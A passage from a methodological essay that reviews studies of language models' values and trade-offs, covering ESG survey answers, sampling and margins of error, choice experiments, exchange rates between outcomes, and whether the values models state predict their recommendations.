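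These findings are compatible because temperature matters little when a model strongly favours one answer, and averaging over many questions or simulated people can hide its effect on each one. On a single question, such as the trade-off question, a model that is nearly undecided can look certain at temperature 0.

Libovický tested the effect on a whole survey. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, with the whole questionnaire in one conversation. Libovický compared greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token, with sampling at temperature 0.7. The models either gave a number directly or reasoned first. Libovický then put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the squared difference between the model's average answer and the average among people in a given country. The table shows the mean over all questions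 for the English questionnaire and people in the US, where lower numbers mean a closer match:

| | Direct answer, greedy | Direct answer, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

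Libovický calculated the same measure between pairs of countries. It was 0.009 for the US and the UK and 0.069 for Germany and Iran, the largest among the six countries in the study. When Mistral reasoned first, its answers with greedy decoding were much further from Americans' than Germans' were from Iranians'. With sampling, they were as close to Americans' as British answers were to Czech ones. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about the same model by changing only the decoding method.

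Sampling brought every model's answers closer to those of Americans, but part of this improvement comes from averaging. A greedy run gives one whole number per question, which can rarely equal the average answer of thousands of people, while an average of many samples can. Having the models reason before answering had no consistent effect. With sampling, it improved the match for three models and worsened it for EuroLLM, and with greedy decoding, it improved the match for two models and worsened it for two.

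Libovický recommends having models reason before they answer and sampling their answers repeatedly. The recommended number is "dozens of samples" in the abstract and at least 100 in the conclusion. The measure in the table took about 100 samples to settle, and a measure that compared the full distribution of answers took several hundred. Most of the earlier studies Libovický reviewed used between one and ten samples. For a single question on which a model is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 samples, 18 with 30, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400.

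### When every answer is the same

The usual margin of error for a share $\hat{p}$ from $n$ runs is $1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. If every run gives the same answer, this is zero, which would imply certainty after only two runs. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids this problem. When all $n$ answers agree, its lower limit is

$$\frac{n}{n + z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Park used this limit for the dilemmas in which all 50 answers agreed. It comes to 50/53.84, or 0.929, so the model might still give the other answer in up to about 7% of runs. Ten identical answers give a lower limit of 72%, 100 give 96%, and 1,000 give 99.6%.

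Each limit applies only to the prompt and temperature used in the runs. Claude 3 Haiku chose 11 to 50 basis points in all of Li and Yu's 100 runs, which gives a lower limit of 96% on the probability of that answer. But at a temperature near 0, almost any model would repeat its most probable answer that often, even if that answer had a probability of only 40% at temperature 1.

### 1,200 answers or twelve models?

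Combining models creates a further problem. On Li and Yu's trade-off question, seven models accepted some sacrifice in every run, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 33%, GPT-4.1 in 32% and DeepSeek V3.1 in 10%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. The average is about 65%. If the 1,200 answers came from 1,200 independent respondents, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1{,}200}} \approx 0.027$$

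But two answers from the same model are usually identical, so the sample is closer to twelve respondents than to 1,200. A calculation that treats each model as one unit uses the standard deviation of the twelve shares, which is 0.449, and a multiplier of 2.20 because there are so few units:

$$2.20 \times \frac{0.449}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.285$$

The interval now runs from roughly 36% to 93%, so the data are compatible with either a minority or nearly all of such models' answers accepting a sacrifice.

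Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same model. The design effect ranges from 1, when answers from the same model are no more alike than answers from different models ($\rho = 0$), to $m$, when each model always gives the same answer ($\rho = 1$). Li and Yu's table implies a $\rho$ of about 0.82. With 100 answers per model, the design effect is about 82, so the 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 15 independent ones.

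Miller warns against this kind of pooling. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Miller also shows that repeating questions has diminishing returns, because it reduces only the variation between runs. Li and Yu's margin of error would have been about 31 points with one run per model and 29 with ten. The remaining 90 runs hardly reduced it further and would have been more useful for testing other wordings.

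The correct margin of error depends on whether a researcher wants to know about these twelve models or about models of this kind in general, and the 3-point margin is correct for neither. For the average of these twelve, with this prompt and these settings, the margin is only about 1 point, because the models are fixed and most barely varied between runs. For models of this kind in general, it is about 29 points.

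Even the wider interval assumes that Li and Yu drew their models at random from a larger population, but they selected them to cover major developers and several generations. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods, which would leave fewer than twelve independent units. Treating the five developers as the units gives an average of 63% and an interval from 15% to more than 100%, an impossible value that shows how little five units can establish. The results give little sign that the developer mattered on this question. OpenAI's models ranged from 0% to 100% and Google's two were at opposite extremes, although all three of Anthropic's always accepted a sacrifice. Twelve models are too few to settle whether the developer mattered, and no interval calculated from them applies to the models of late 2026.

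### Are models more uniform than investors?

Li and Yu repeatedly describe the models' views as far more uniform than investors', but this compares variation between runs of one model with variation between people. People differ in their experience, clients and opinions. Runs of one model with one prompt differ only because of random sampling and small computing effects. The human equivalent would be to ask one fund manager the same question 100 times and erase the manager's memory after each answer.

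Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate a person's ability from 1 to 5 based on sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" with the word "even" or "only" added. At temperature 1, all 2,400 of Llama's ratings for the "only" sentences were 5, while people's ratings varied and averaged 4.31. On a subset of the sentences, Llama's ratings stayed highly stable even at temperature 2. Raising the temperature can't reproduce human disagreement if the model gives nearly all its probability to one answer.

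To compare uniformity fairly, one can pick two respondents at random and calculate the chance that they choose the same option. Li and Yu's trade-off table gives these results:

| Two answers from | Chance that they match |
|---|---|
| The same model | 90% |
| Two different models | 33% |
| Two different fund managers | 30% |

On this question, the models are hardly more uniform than the managers. The appearance of uniformity comes from models agreeing with themselves.

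On other questions, models agree with one another. For example, all twelve expressed high concern about climate change. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 nations. The models' answers to at least five of its 14 finance questions didn't vary at all, even at a temperature of 0.7. Researchers therefore have to check question by question whether models are more uniform than people.

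The role prompt may also make the answers more uniform. The 509 managers ran different funds for different clients, while every model received the same one-line description of a portfolio manager. A fairer test would give each run the details of a different real manager's fund. If the answers still varied less than the managers' did, that would be better evidence that models underestimate how much investors disagree.

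### How answers go together

A model can match people's average answer to each question and still combine answers in ways that people don't. Suppose half of investors worry about climate change and would accept a lower return, while the other half don't worry and wouldn't accept one. If a model's answers expressed worry in half of its runs and, independently, accepted a lower return in half, both averages would match the investors'. But a quarter of the runs would combine worry with refusing a lower return, and another quarter would combine no worry with accepting one, though no investor in the example holds either combination.

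Libovický introduced the self-correlation distance to detect such mismatches. For each pair of questions $i$ and $j$, it uses the correlation $r_{ij}$ between a model's answers across runs and the correlation $h_{ij}$ between people's answers. The distance is larger the more these differ:

$$D \propto \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(r_{ij} - h_{ij})^2}$$

The distance between the populations of two countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. The distance between the four models and Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13 when the models answered in English. Mistral matched Americans' averages best when it reasoned first and sampled its answers, but its distance from Americans in that set-up was 1.62. Llama 3's averages were further from Americans', but its distance was smaller, at 1.29.

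Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than Americans' answers were (an overall strength of 2.80, compared with 1.66), so knowing one of its answers helped more in predicting the others. Libovický interprets such patterns as overly simple and rigid. Some of the rigidity may come from the procedure, because each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation and could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. People also remember their earlier answers, but perhaps less exactly.

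For investors' questions, this measure could test whether a simulated manager who considers ES performance financially important also tends to say it involves no trade-off, as a real manager might. The test requires answers that vary between runs and a record of which answers came from the same conversation. Greedy decoding makes every conversation the same, so there is no variation to correlate.

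## Can a trade-off rate be inferred from many choices instead of one question?

A discrete choice experiment can show what a model would do if the sacrifice were larger or the benefit smaller, which asking one question 100 times cannot. The respondent makes many choices between options that differ in several attributes, such as a fund's return, fee and emissions, and the researcher varies those attributes from one choice to the next. The pattern of choices shows how much each attribute influenced the respondent's decisions.

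Inferring the rate from many choices avoids several problems with Li and Yu's trade-off question. Each option states its return and what it achieves, so respondents have less to imagine. They see no brackets, and they can't answer that there is no trade-off. But the result still depends on the prompt, and the calculation requires an assumption about how respondents weigh the attributes.

### From choices to a price

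Suppose funds differ in two ways: whether they make a particular emissions cut, and how many basis points of annual return they give up. The usual model treats the appeal of fund $j$ as a weighted sum plus a random term:

$$U_j = \beta_E E_j + \beta_C C_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $E_j$ is 1 if the fund makes the cut and 0 if it doesn't, $C_j$ is the return given up, and $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else that affects the choice. The coefficients $\beta_E$ and $\beta_C$ are the weights. If $V_j$ is the appeal without the random term, the logit model gives the probability of choosing fund A over fund B:

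$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(V_A - V_B))}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options. The researcher looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

Willingness to pay is the cost $c$ at which the emissions cut is only just worth having, so that its benefit and its cost cancel out:

$$\beta_E + \beta_C\, c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = -\frac{\beta_E}{\beta_C}$$

A higher cost makes a fund less appealing, so $\beta_C$ is negative and the minus sign makes the trade-off rate positive. In a hypothetical example, the emissions cut has a coefficient of 1.2 and each basis point of lost annual return has a coefficient of −0.08, so the cut is worth 1.2/0.08, or 15 basis points a year. A fund that makes the cut would win about 60% of choices against an otherwise identical fund if the cut cost 10 basis points, 50% at 15 and 31% at 25.

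If the respondent chooses more randomly, both coefficients shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 15. Raising a model's temperature from 0.5 to 1 would have this effect if the model answers with a single letter and its scores follow the weighted sum. Willingness to pay is therefore less sensitive to temperature than the percentages from one repeated question. At temperature 0, the model in the example would always accept a cost of 14 basis points and always refuse 16, so the researcher could still locate the limit but not the size of the coefficients.

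The formula also assumes that every basis point counts equally. A fund manager who readily accepts a loss of 5 basis points but considers 50 a breach of duty has no single trade-off rate, and the ratio would not show this.

### Index fund investors

*Sustainability Preferences of Index Fund Investors* (Bauer, Dong and Jiao, 2025) used this method with 457 clients of Meesman, a Dutch index fund provider. Each client made 12 choices between three hypothetical funds, plus one attention check. The funds differed in expected return (4%, 7% or 10% a year), fee (0.5%, 1% or 1.5%), ESG category (grey, light green or dark green) and how they selected companies. One of the three was always the same conventional fund, with a 7% return and a 0.5% fee.

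The most popular green funds were those that exclude industries such as tobacco and controversial weapons. Excluding them had a coefficient of 3.630, compared with 1.132 for each percentage point of return and −2.791 for each point of fees. On average, the investors would give up 3.2 points of annual return for this exclusion (3.630/1.132), or pay 1.3 points more in fees (3.630/2.791).

These two figures should be much closer together. A point of fees costs an investor as much as a point of return if the stated returns are before fees, and the fee shouldn't matter if they are after fees. The investors treated a point of fees as about two and a half times as important as a point of return, perhaps because only the fees are certain. Reporting only one of the figures would make the trade-off rate look more definite than it is.

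The amounts offered also matter, as brackets do in a survey. The smallest difference between two returns was 3 percentage points, or 300 basis points, so the returns alone could not distinguish an investor who would give up 10 basis points from one who would give up 200. The largest difference in fees was 1 point, so the estimate of 1.3 points is larger than any fee difference the investors had to consider. To test Li and Yu's question this way, a researcher would need differences in return of a few basis points as well as larger ones.

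The investors didn't value dark green funds more than light green ones, so their choices may express general approval of green funds rather than a price for a given amount of sustainability. A scope test checks for this. The average willingness to pay also hides large differences between investors. Bauer and colleagues sorted them into four groups, and ESG hardly mattered to one group, which made up about 13% of the sample. A language model that matched the average would poorly predict what those investors want.

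### Hotel rooms

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* applied the method to models that book hotel rooms for a user. The researchers combined six features and five prices, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, into 480 possible rooms, and paired these at random into 240 choices. Each model, run at temperature 0, had to pick room A or B for the user. The researchers left out the GPT-5 family because it doesn't support that setting.

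They report results for three models and compare them with a 2015 study of what people would pay for the same features at a Hong Kong hotel. The table shows willingness to pay per night in Hong Kong dollars when the prompt contained no information about the user:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
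| Hotel club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the free mini bar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Fit of the logit model | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 | |

The fit is a pseudo-$R^2$, which compares how probable the observed choices are with and without information about the rooms. It is 0 if the rooms' features don't help explain the choices and 1 if they explain every choice perfectly.

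The researchers also tried four smaller models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku. They excluded these models because the fit was poor, the models favoured whichever room came first, and some estimates implied that the models preferred higher prices. Dividing by a price coefficient with the wrong sign doesn't give an interpretable willingness to pay. The published results therefore describe only models that passed this screening.

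The remaining models also had a position bias. Dividing the logit model's constant for the room's position by the price coefficient gives this bias in Hong Kong dollars. Being listed first was worth roughly HK$960 for Llama 3.3 70B, almost twice as much as a harbour view, and about HK$100 for Gemini.

Swapping the two rooms in every pair changed some estimates substantially, even though including the constant should remove the effect of position from them. Llama's willingness to pay for a view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Some of this is probably estimation error, since 240 choices are too few to estimate the value of a minor feature precisely. Gemini's estimate barely moved, from HK$264 to HK$241.

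### Why a good fit does not show a stable preference

Fit measures how well one set of weights describes the choices a model makes under one prompt. A good fit doesn't show that another prompt would produce the same weights. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so price predicted its choices perfectly. That fit shows only that Gemini followed the description closely.

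Small changes to the descriptions had large effects. When the prompt no longer explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's willingness to pay for it fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Averaged over both orders, willingness to pay for club access fell by almost half for all three models. A longer, more flattering description of the harbour view doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

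Some of this effect is reasonable, because a guest who doesn't know that breakfast is included should pay less. But a hotel or fund company could exploit it by describing its best feature at length. In an ESG experiment, describing the emissions cut in detail but giving only a number for the return could overstate how much weight a model gives to emissions.

Information about the user mattered even more. When the prompt included three past choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose 6.4 times for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. The resulting estimates were between about HK$8,500 and HK$12,000 a night, although the most expensive room cost HK$3,200. An assistant should learn from a customer's past choices, but three bookings are weak evidence for such a large change.

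Amounts like these result from dividing by the price coefficient, which makes estimated willingness to pay grow without limit as the effect of price on a model's choices approaches zero. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything, Gemini's estimate for club access was HK$92,562. This doesn't show that Gemini would pay that much, because prices in any pair differed by at most HK$1,600. Every estimate above that amount, including Llama's original HK$1,874, is an extrapolation, and a researcher should report it as "more than HK$1,600".

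The same could happen with ESG if a role prompt describes a fund whose clients care little about returns. The coefficient on return would then be close to zero, and the model would appear to accept an enormous loss of return.

### A manager that weighs four groups

The hotel study measures what a model would spend on a customer's behalf. Foster and Rawski come closer to the ESG question in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, where Llama 3.1 8B runs an invented company. The model made 1,000 decisions about wages, prices or spending that benefits society. Each decision had two to five options, and the prompt gave each option's dollar effect on shareholders, employees, consumers and society. In one example, a wage of $8.19 left shareholders with $1,486 and employees with $989, while a wage of $11.32 left shareholders with a loss of $31 and employees with $2,507.

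Foster and Rawski assumed that the model maximised a function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), again with a random term:

$$U = \left(\theta_{SH}W_{SH}^{\rho} + \theta_{EM}W_{EM}^{\rho} + \theta_{CU}W_{CU}^{\rho} + \theta_{SOC}W_{SOC}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Each $W$ is the welfare of one group in dollars, and each $\theta$ is the weight on that group. The weights add up to 1. The parameter $\rho$ describes how easily a gain for one group makes up for another's loss. If $\rho$ is 1, a dollar for society always replaces the same amount for shareholders. As $\rho$ falls, the function puts more emphasis on whichever group has least. The trade-off rate between society and shareholders is

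$$\frac{\theta_{SOC}}{\theta_{SH}}\left(\frac{W_{SH}}{W_{SOC}}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

The estimated weights were 0.381 for employees, 0.339 for shareholders, 0.151 for society and 0.128 for consumers, with $\rho$ at 0.794. When shareholders and society are equally well off, another dollar for society is worth as much as about 45 cents for shareholders. When shareholders have four times as much as society, it is worth as much as about 59 cents for shareholders.

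This model favoured employees and shareholders over consumers and society, whereas most of Li and Yu's models would accept a loss of return for better ES performance. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the "social" part of ESG includes how a company treats its workers, and employees received the largest weight. The three groups other than shareholders had a combined weight of 0.66.

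A manager that puts a lower weight on society may also still be willing to spend money on it. With equal welfare, the estimated function implies that a shareholder's dollar is worth spending if it produces more than about $2.25 of benefit for society. The paper describes an invented economy in which each dollar produced at least $4.50. A manager with these weights would usually spend the money, and might well say in a survey that it tolerates some sacrifice.

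Li and Yu's question also uses a label that people tend to approve of, "ES performance", and doesn't specify the benefit, whereas the table of dollar amounts has no such label and shows exactly who loses. The models differ too, since Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that Li and Yu didn't test. A researcher would have to give the same model both tasks to find out which of these differences matters.

The weights are not a clean measure of the model's default disposition either. Foster and Rawski intended these prompts to be free of context, and had a larger Llama model write them. But their printed example describes a company that aims to balance the interests of its stakeholders. When the prompts instead described a profit-maximising company, the weight on shareholders rose to 0.573 and the weight on society fell to 0.012. The weight on employees stayed high, at 0.414.

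The weight on society may also be affected by a sign error. In slides for a talk on the study, Foster and Rawski show the same wage example with society at −$15.63, which represents pollution that the company has not prevented. The paper treats the company's side effects as benefits and gives society +$1,563 (its other amounts are also 100 times larger). By the paper's formula, society's benefit in this example could be no more than about $670. If the paper reversed the sign in every scenario, options with more spending on society would have shown society worse off, and the estimate of 0.151 would be meaningless. The wage decisions would not have this problem because they only move money between shareholders and employees.

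### Exchange rates between lives

Choice experiments need options with shared attributes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, dropped this requirement in order to compare very different things. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They then estimated a separate utility for each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ depends on how far apart the two averages are, relative to this variation:

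$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution converts $z$ into a probability. If the two averages are equal, $z$ is 0 and the probability is 50%. If $z$ is 1, the probability is 84%.

Unlike the hotel study, this one tested its estimates on comparisons held out from fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92% of these correctly, compared with 50% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. More capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models.

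To get an exchange rate, a researcher estimates the utility of different quantities of each good and finds the quantities with equal utility. If saving 10 people in one country has the same utility as saving 20 in another, the exchange rate is 2 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues found unequal exchange rates even in models that, when asked directly, deny valuing some people's lives more than others'.

Such rates can exaggerate small differences. Suppose a model's utility for saving $N$ people is $a \ln N + b$, with the same $a$ for two countries but a $b$ that is 0.3 higher for one of them. The exchange rate is then $\exp(0.3/a)$, which is about 1.6 to 1 if $a$ is 0.6 and about 4.5 to 1 if $a$ is 0.2. The preference for one country is equally strong in both cases, but with the smaller $a$, utility rises more slowly with the number of people, so it takes many more people to offset that preference.

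One objection is that the model was forced to choose. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when it could answer "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues' design partly addresses this, because they asked about each pair 20 times, 10 in each order, so a model that always picks the option labelled A scores 50% and counts as indifferent. But a model that consistently breaks near-ties in favour of one country would still appear to have a preference.

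Another objection is that a consistent ranking doesn't require values. A program that scored each outcome by how pleasant it sounds would also rank outcomes consistently, and its scores would predict its choices in new comparisons well. Mazeika and colleagues point to evidence that the utilities reflect more than this. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Larger models also more often named their highest-utility option when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. This evidence makes a simple pleasantness score a less likely explanation, although a model that has learned how people make such choices might behave the same way.

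Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their wording, which presents each outcome as an observation about the world without saying what else is true. A model that believes cancer has already been cured would assign little value to news of a cure. They found little distortion in practice, but differences between models could still partly reflect different beliefs, as they do on Li and Yu's question.

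The prompts also asked for only the letter A or B, so the models could not write out any reasoning before answering. Mazeika has since said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason first. If so, the original rates describe the answers a model gives without reasoning and may poorly predict what it would do in a task where it reasons.

### Do models reproduce the size of human trade-offs?

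Testing whether reasoning makes a trade-off rate more accurate requires human data. Abdel Haq and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Americans who chose between life stories. They estimated how much a change in income, length of life or hardship at work affected each choice, then divided the other coefficients by the income coefficient. This is the same calculation as in a choice experiment on funds, with income in place of return.

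GPT-5.4 answered once with a single letter and once after reasoning. Its coefficients imply these differences from the human trade-off rates:

| | Letter only | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Cost of hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

Without reasoning, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, though the human estimates were imprecise. With reasoning, the difference in the value of a longer life was statistically significant. Yet reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which story a person would choose, raising its correlation with people's choices from 0.33 to 0.36.

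These results are compatible because predicting a choice mostly requires knowing which option is better overall, and a longer life with more income is better under almost any trade-off rate. The rate matters only when one option offers more income and the other a longer life. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model focus on the most salient features of a story, while trade-offs between income and longevity may depend more on intuition.

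GPT-5.4 also had a different order bias from people, who slightly favoured the story they saw first. When it answered with a single letter, GPT-5.4 favoured the second story, and the effect was about five times as large. The researchers could still estimate its trade-off rates because they included order in the calculation and had nearly 30,000 choices. In a survey with one question and one fixed order, a bias of that size could have determined the answer.

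Telling GPT-5.4 a respondent's age, sex and family situation, or even their attitudes to money and risk, didn't meaningfully improve the match. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did worse. No comparable test appears to exist for ESG. A model might accurately predict which of two funds investors would pick and still be wrong by half or more about how much return they would give up.

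## Do stated trade-offs predict what models recommend and do?

A trade-off rate inferred from many choices still comes from questions that a researcher invented. Survey answers help someone who relies on a model only if they predict things like which funds it will recommend and whether its advice will change when an employer pushes for higher returns.

### What would count as a prediction

In Li and Yu's survey, Claude 3 Haiku always accepted a sacrifice of 11 to 50 basis points, while Claude Sonnet 4, from the same developer, always chose 1 to 10. If each model then had to pick one of two funds, and the greener fund returned 11 basis points less a year, the survey would predict that Claude 3 Haiku would pick the greener fund and Claude Sonnet 4 wouldn't. A forecast based only on the developer, or only on the wording of the task, would be the same for both models.

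The survey has predictive validity if it beats those simpler forecasts. In a regression, that means the survey answer still matters after accounting for the task and the developer:

$$y_{mt} = \alpha_t + \gamma_{d(m)} + \beta s_m + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here $y_{mt}$ is how often model $m$ picks the greener option in task $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the average for that task, $\gamma_{d(m)}$ is how far the developer's models usually depart from it, $s_m$ is the model's survey answer, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is the remaining error. If the survey is useful, $\beta$ will be positive and the survey answers will improve forecasts for models left out of the estimation. Testing this takes many models, because with Li and Yu's twelve, even a simple correlation between answers and choices would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

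There appears to be no published study in which the same models answer the ESG question and build portfolios. Studies of portfolio advice show that models recommend different allocations, which stated trade-offs could predict. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo put the largest share of the money in stocks, GPT-4o favoured savings, and Qwen-Plus put 65% in mutual funds.

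Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented clients, and estimated which client details drove the allocations. For the share in equities, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o and 55% with the full-sized GPT-5.4. The products included no ESG fund, but a researcher could add some and ask the same models the survey question. However, without web search, 89% to 100% of the models' allocations were multiples of 5%, so rounding could hide a preference worth less than that.

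### Business dilemmas under pressure

Park's 20 business dilemmas come closer to testing conduct, because they test whether a model keeps its recommendation when pressured to put the company's finances first. Park tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the post-trained Instruct model.

Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without pressure and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the value-based option at least half the time without pressure and less than half the time with it.

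| | Llama base | Llama Instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas where the model favoured the value-based option | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average share of value-based answers in those dilemmas, without pressure | 58% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| The same share under pressure | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Reversals | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |

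Park concludes that post-training makes recommendations much harder to change. However, the reversal rates overstate the difference because the base model started near 50%, where a small shift can change the majority. GPT-5 mini's average fell the most, by 26 percentage points, compared with 15 for the base model and 10 for Llama Instruct. Chance probably also caused some of the base model's reversals, because a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 points over 50 runs.

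Park also calculated how far a model has to move before its majority answer flips. If $p$ is the share of value-based answers without pressure, the distance is

$$\kappa_{\text{rev}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even split and the model's usual answers. It is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and here it is 0 when $p$ is 50%, 0.51 at 90% and 1.61 at 99%. If the distance predicts behaviour, the answers a model gives most consistently should be the hardest to reverse.

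Within Llama Instruct, this was roughly true. In ten dilemmas, the model gave the value-based answer in 50% to 96% of runs, and four of these answers reversed under at least one kind of pressure. In the other nine, the share was 98% or 100%, and no answer reversed under any pressure. If the shares were unrelated to the reversals, all four reversals would fall in the first group only about 5% of the time.

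GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were equally consistent without pressure but differed under it, so the same rule fails when comparing models. A survey that asks the investor question only in a neutral setting would not detect such a difference.

Steadiness on one subject also didn't carry over to others. GPT-5 mini never reversed in the 24 combinations about honesty or physical safety, but it reversed in 7 of the 9 about the welfare of third parties. Claude Haiku 4.5's only reversal was also about third parties. This category contains only three dilemmas, but it is the closest to ES performance, which often concerns harm to people outside the company.

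The results are good evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 had stable defaults in these dilemmas. They are little evidence of how it would answer a question in basis points, because the dilemmas don't state how much return each option costs. A model might stop a contaminated production line if that cost 5 basis points of return but not if it cost 500. Reversing a choice because bankruptcy is imminent isn't necessarily a fault, since bankruptcy is relevant to the decision. The value-based option was also always option B, so a bias towards the second option or its letter could look like commitment to a value.

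### Which stakeholders come first

In a second study, Park gave the two Llama models eight business decisions and asked them to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority. In one decision, a firm has to cut costs. Shareholders want aggressive cuts, employees want no layoffs, and the sustainability request is to spare environmental programmes. Each model answered each question 50 times, with the stakeholders in random order.

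The base model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers, and the Instruct model did so in 28%. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Post-training therefore changed whose interests came first but barely changed how unequal the weights were. The total distance from equal weights was 0.316 before post-training and 0.300 after.

Park found statistically significant changes only for shareholders, customers and employees. This doesn't establish a shift from profit to ESG, because a model can rank shareholders lower without ranking sustainability higher. The ranking may also predict choices poorly. In Foster and Rawski's choice experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave consumers the smallest weight of any group, while Park's Instruct model ranked customers first more often than any other group. The tasks differ too much to show that the model contradicts itself, but using the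 ranking to predict the choices would have given the wrong result for customers.

### Stated values and choices outside finance

Several researchers have compared what models say they value with what the models choose. All of them found a gap, but its size depends on the method. For example, Mahajan and colleagues found that it depends on whether the questions allow neutral answers.

*Alignment Revisited* pairs 23 general questions with concrete choices. One general question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The model then has to choose "she" or "he" in a sentence about a nurse and another about an engineer. A model's deviation is the difference between how often it endorses a principle and how often its choices follow that principle. Deviation ranges from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk,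 GPT-4.1 always endorsed one principle and always acted on the opposite one, which gave it a deviation of 1.

Not all of these deviations are contradictions. Another general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching choice, the model plays a man named Peter and says which of two women he likes. A model could describe most people accurately and still choose differently as Peter. Random variation also raises the average deviation. If a model were evenly split on both the principle and the choice, two sets of ten answers would still differ by about 0.18 on average.

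*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of choices. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice, a fifth of them about finance and investing, into 15,000 multiple-choice questions. The four options in each question expressed different values from a standard list of ten, such as security, achievement and universalism, which includes protecting nature. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about the same values. Forty-seven Americans also completed the questionnaire, and each answered a sample of the questions.

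Across the ten values, questionnaire scores correlated with choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. At 0.32, the questionnaire accounts for about 10% of the variation in how often models chose each value. The models understood the values, since four of them picked the right option 88.7% of the time when told which value to look for. But rewording the prompt changed the questionnaire scores more than the choices, and such noise lowers a correlation.

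Every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99 in how often they chose each value, so a model's questionnaire scores could hardly improve a forecast of its choices. The people's average choices also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models'. Much of this agreement may arise because some options were better advice than others, whatever the adviser's values. For example, an option that expresses a desire for power is often bad advice for someone with a family problem.

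Advice in a model's own words avoids the problem of fixed options. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked models whether their advice in a given situation should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. The models then wrote the advice, either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and two other models labelled the values in the advice. The table shows how well these labels matched the stated values across 500 situations. The score is macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and is 1 for a perfect match.

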